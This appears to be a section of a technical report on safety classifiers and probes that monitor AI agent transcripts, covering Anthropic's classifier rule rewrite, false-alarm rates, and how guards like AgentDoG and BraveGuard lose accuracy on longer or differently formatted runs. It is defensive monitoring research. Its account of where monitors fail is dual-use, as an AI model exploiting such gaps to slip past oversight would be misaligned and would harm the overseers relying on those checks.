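Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that define what it should block, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Users should now see far fewer interruptions when they ask about lab results or symptoms. Professional work in virology, toxicology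 and molecular design still goes to a weaker model.

The 85% reduction in false alarms doesn't show how much the classifier's judgement improved, because part of it came from narrowing what the classifier was supposed to block, and a higher threshold alone could produce a fall that large. If benign scores follow a bell curve and 5% exceed the threshold, raising it by 0.8 standard deviations cuts false alarms by 85% without any retraining. Measuring the improvement in judgement would require the miss rates before and after the update, and Anthropic has published neither. The 85% figure also doesn't separate chat from agent sessions, so the update shows that new rules and data can remove many false alarms, but not whether they can fix errors caused by a shift to agent work.

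### Guards and probes trained on agent transcripts

Several research groups have trained classifiers directly on agent transcripts. These classifiers do far better than chat guards on transcripts similar to their training data, but can lose much of that advantage on other transcripts. All the results in this table concern whether a run was safe, which is a broader question than whether a user misused the agent.

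| Classifier | Data similar to its training data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, 4B | Recall 96%, with 10% of safe runs flagged | Recall 89%, with 61% of safe runs flagged |
| AgentDoG, 7B and 8B | Recall 96–98% | Recall 55–82% |
| Jiao and Anderson, linear probe | Macro-F1 81 | Macro-F1 63 |
| Jiao and Anderson, multi-layer probe | Macro-F1 86 | Macro-F1 66 |

AgentDoG generated over 100,000 synthetic agent runs, kept about half after quality checks and fine-tuned small language models on them. Its first test set, ATBench, used tools that never appeared in training, but the same procedure generated the runs. The 4B model caught 96% of the unsafe runs in ATBench, compared with 7% for Llama Guard 3. The 4B model's published precision implies that it also flagged 10% of the safe runs. At those rates, if 0.1% of real sessions were unsafe, about one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

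*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) retested the 4B model on a newer version of ATBench, whose runs are more than twice as long on average. Accuracy fell from 93% to 64%. Recall held up fairly well, but the figures imply that the share of safe runs flagged rose from 10% to about 61%. A new threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The updated models reached up to 78% accuracy after training on only about 1,000 carefully selected examples, but they also used newer base models and written reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the selection alone.

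*BraveGuard* (2026) reports an outside test in which OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer, ran hazardous tasks using four different language models. The two larger AgentDoG models caught between 55% and 82% of the unsafe runs, while Llama Guard 3 caught at most 7%. Guard models trained for the paper on other OpenClaw runs averaged between 82% and 92%.

Some of that improvement came from flagging more runs overall, including safe ones. For GPT-5.5, the published percentages imply 195 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones. The retrained guards caught 89% to 93% of the unsafe runs, compared with about 60% for AgentDoG. But they also flagged 38% to 47% of the safe runs, compared with 21% to 22% for AgentDoG. The safe runs came from tasks designed to provoke harm, so these false-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary work.

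The retrained guards don't keep their advantage outside their own format, either. BraveGuard's 8B model had 95% recall on the original ATBench, although it flagged roughly a quarter of the safe runs. But on the long runs in *AgentDoG2*, a 4B version had an F1 of 0.5 out of 100. The AgentDoG2 models scored between 59 and 72 on those runs, which were generated the same way as their training data. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, scored 79.

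Jiao and Anderson's experiment is the cleanest comparison because they trained the same probes with and without each test benchmark. The probes read Qwen3-4B's activations as it processed a whole run, and were trained on a mixture of six benchmarks. Performance was measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs. The simplest probe scored 80.7 and the best version 86.2, while AgentDoG, the strongest existing guard they tested, scored 62.3.

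They then removed each benchmark from training in turn and tested on it. The best version fell to 65.7, compared with 61.1 for AgentDoG on the same data. The simplest probe scored 62.6, but on a Llama model it scored 58.3, below AgentDoG. So most of the 24-point lead came from training on labelled examples from the same benchmark. This is a reason for an operator to label transcripts from its own product, even a few thousand, rather than buy a guard that someone else trained on agent data.

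Such probes are at least quick to retrain. The simplest had 5,121 trainable parameters and took 0.36 hours to train, compared with 2.11 hours for fine-tuning the whole model on the same data. The best probe performed as well as full fine-tuning or slightly better.

### Retraining for misuse by users

Alfano and colleagues' probe is the closest of these systems to a misuse classifier for agents, and its results depend on the test data in the same way. At the 5% setting, it caught about 20 percentage points more of the harmful chunks in agent transcripts than a prompted language model, which caught 72.7%. The probe had no such lead on stand-alone harmful requests, which look more like chat. It caught 78.7% of them, while three prompted language models caught about 75% to 77% and raised roughly half as many false alarms. A developer who retrains on agent transcripts should therefore keep testing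 on chat, or run separate classifiers for the two.

With 10,000 labelled chunks, the probe with a memory did about as well as a simpler probe that scored each token separately. With more data, the probe with a memory did better, and it was still improving at a million chunks. Developers with only a few thousand labels would therefore lose little by choosing the simpler design.

Deciding in advance what an alarm is for can also save effort. Probes trained with one label per transcript ranked whole transcripts better than probes trained with a label for every chunk. Chunk labels were better for finding where the harm occurred, which matters if the system has to stop one action and let the rest of the session continue.

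A retrained classifier produces different scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. The operator has to choose a new one using benign sessions that were not in the classifier's training data. Benign sessions from the training data would get unusually low scores, so a threshold based on them would be too low and cause too many false alarms.
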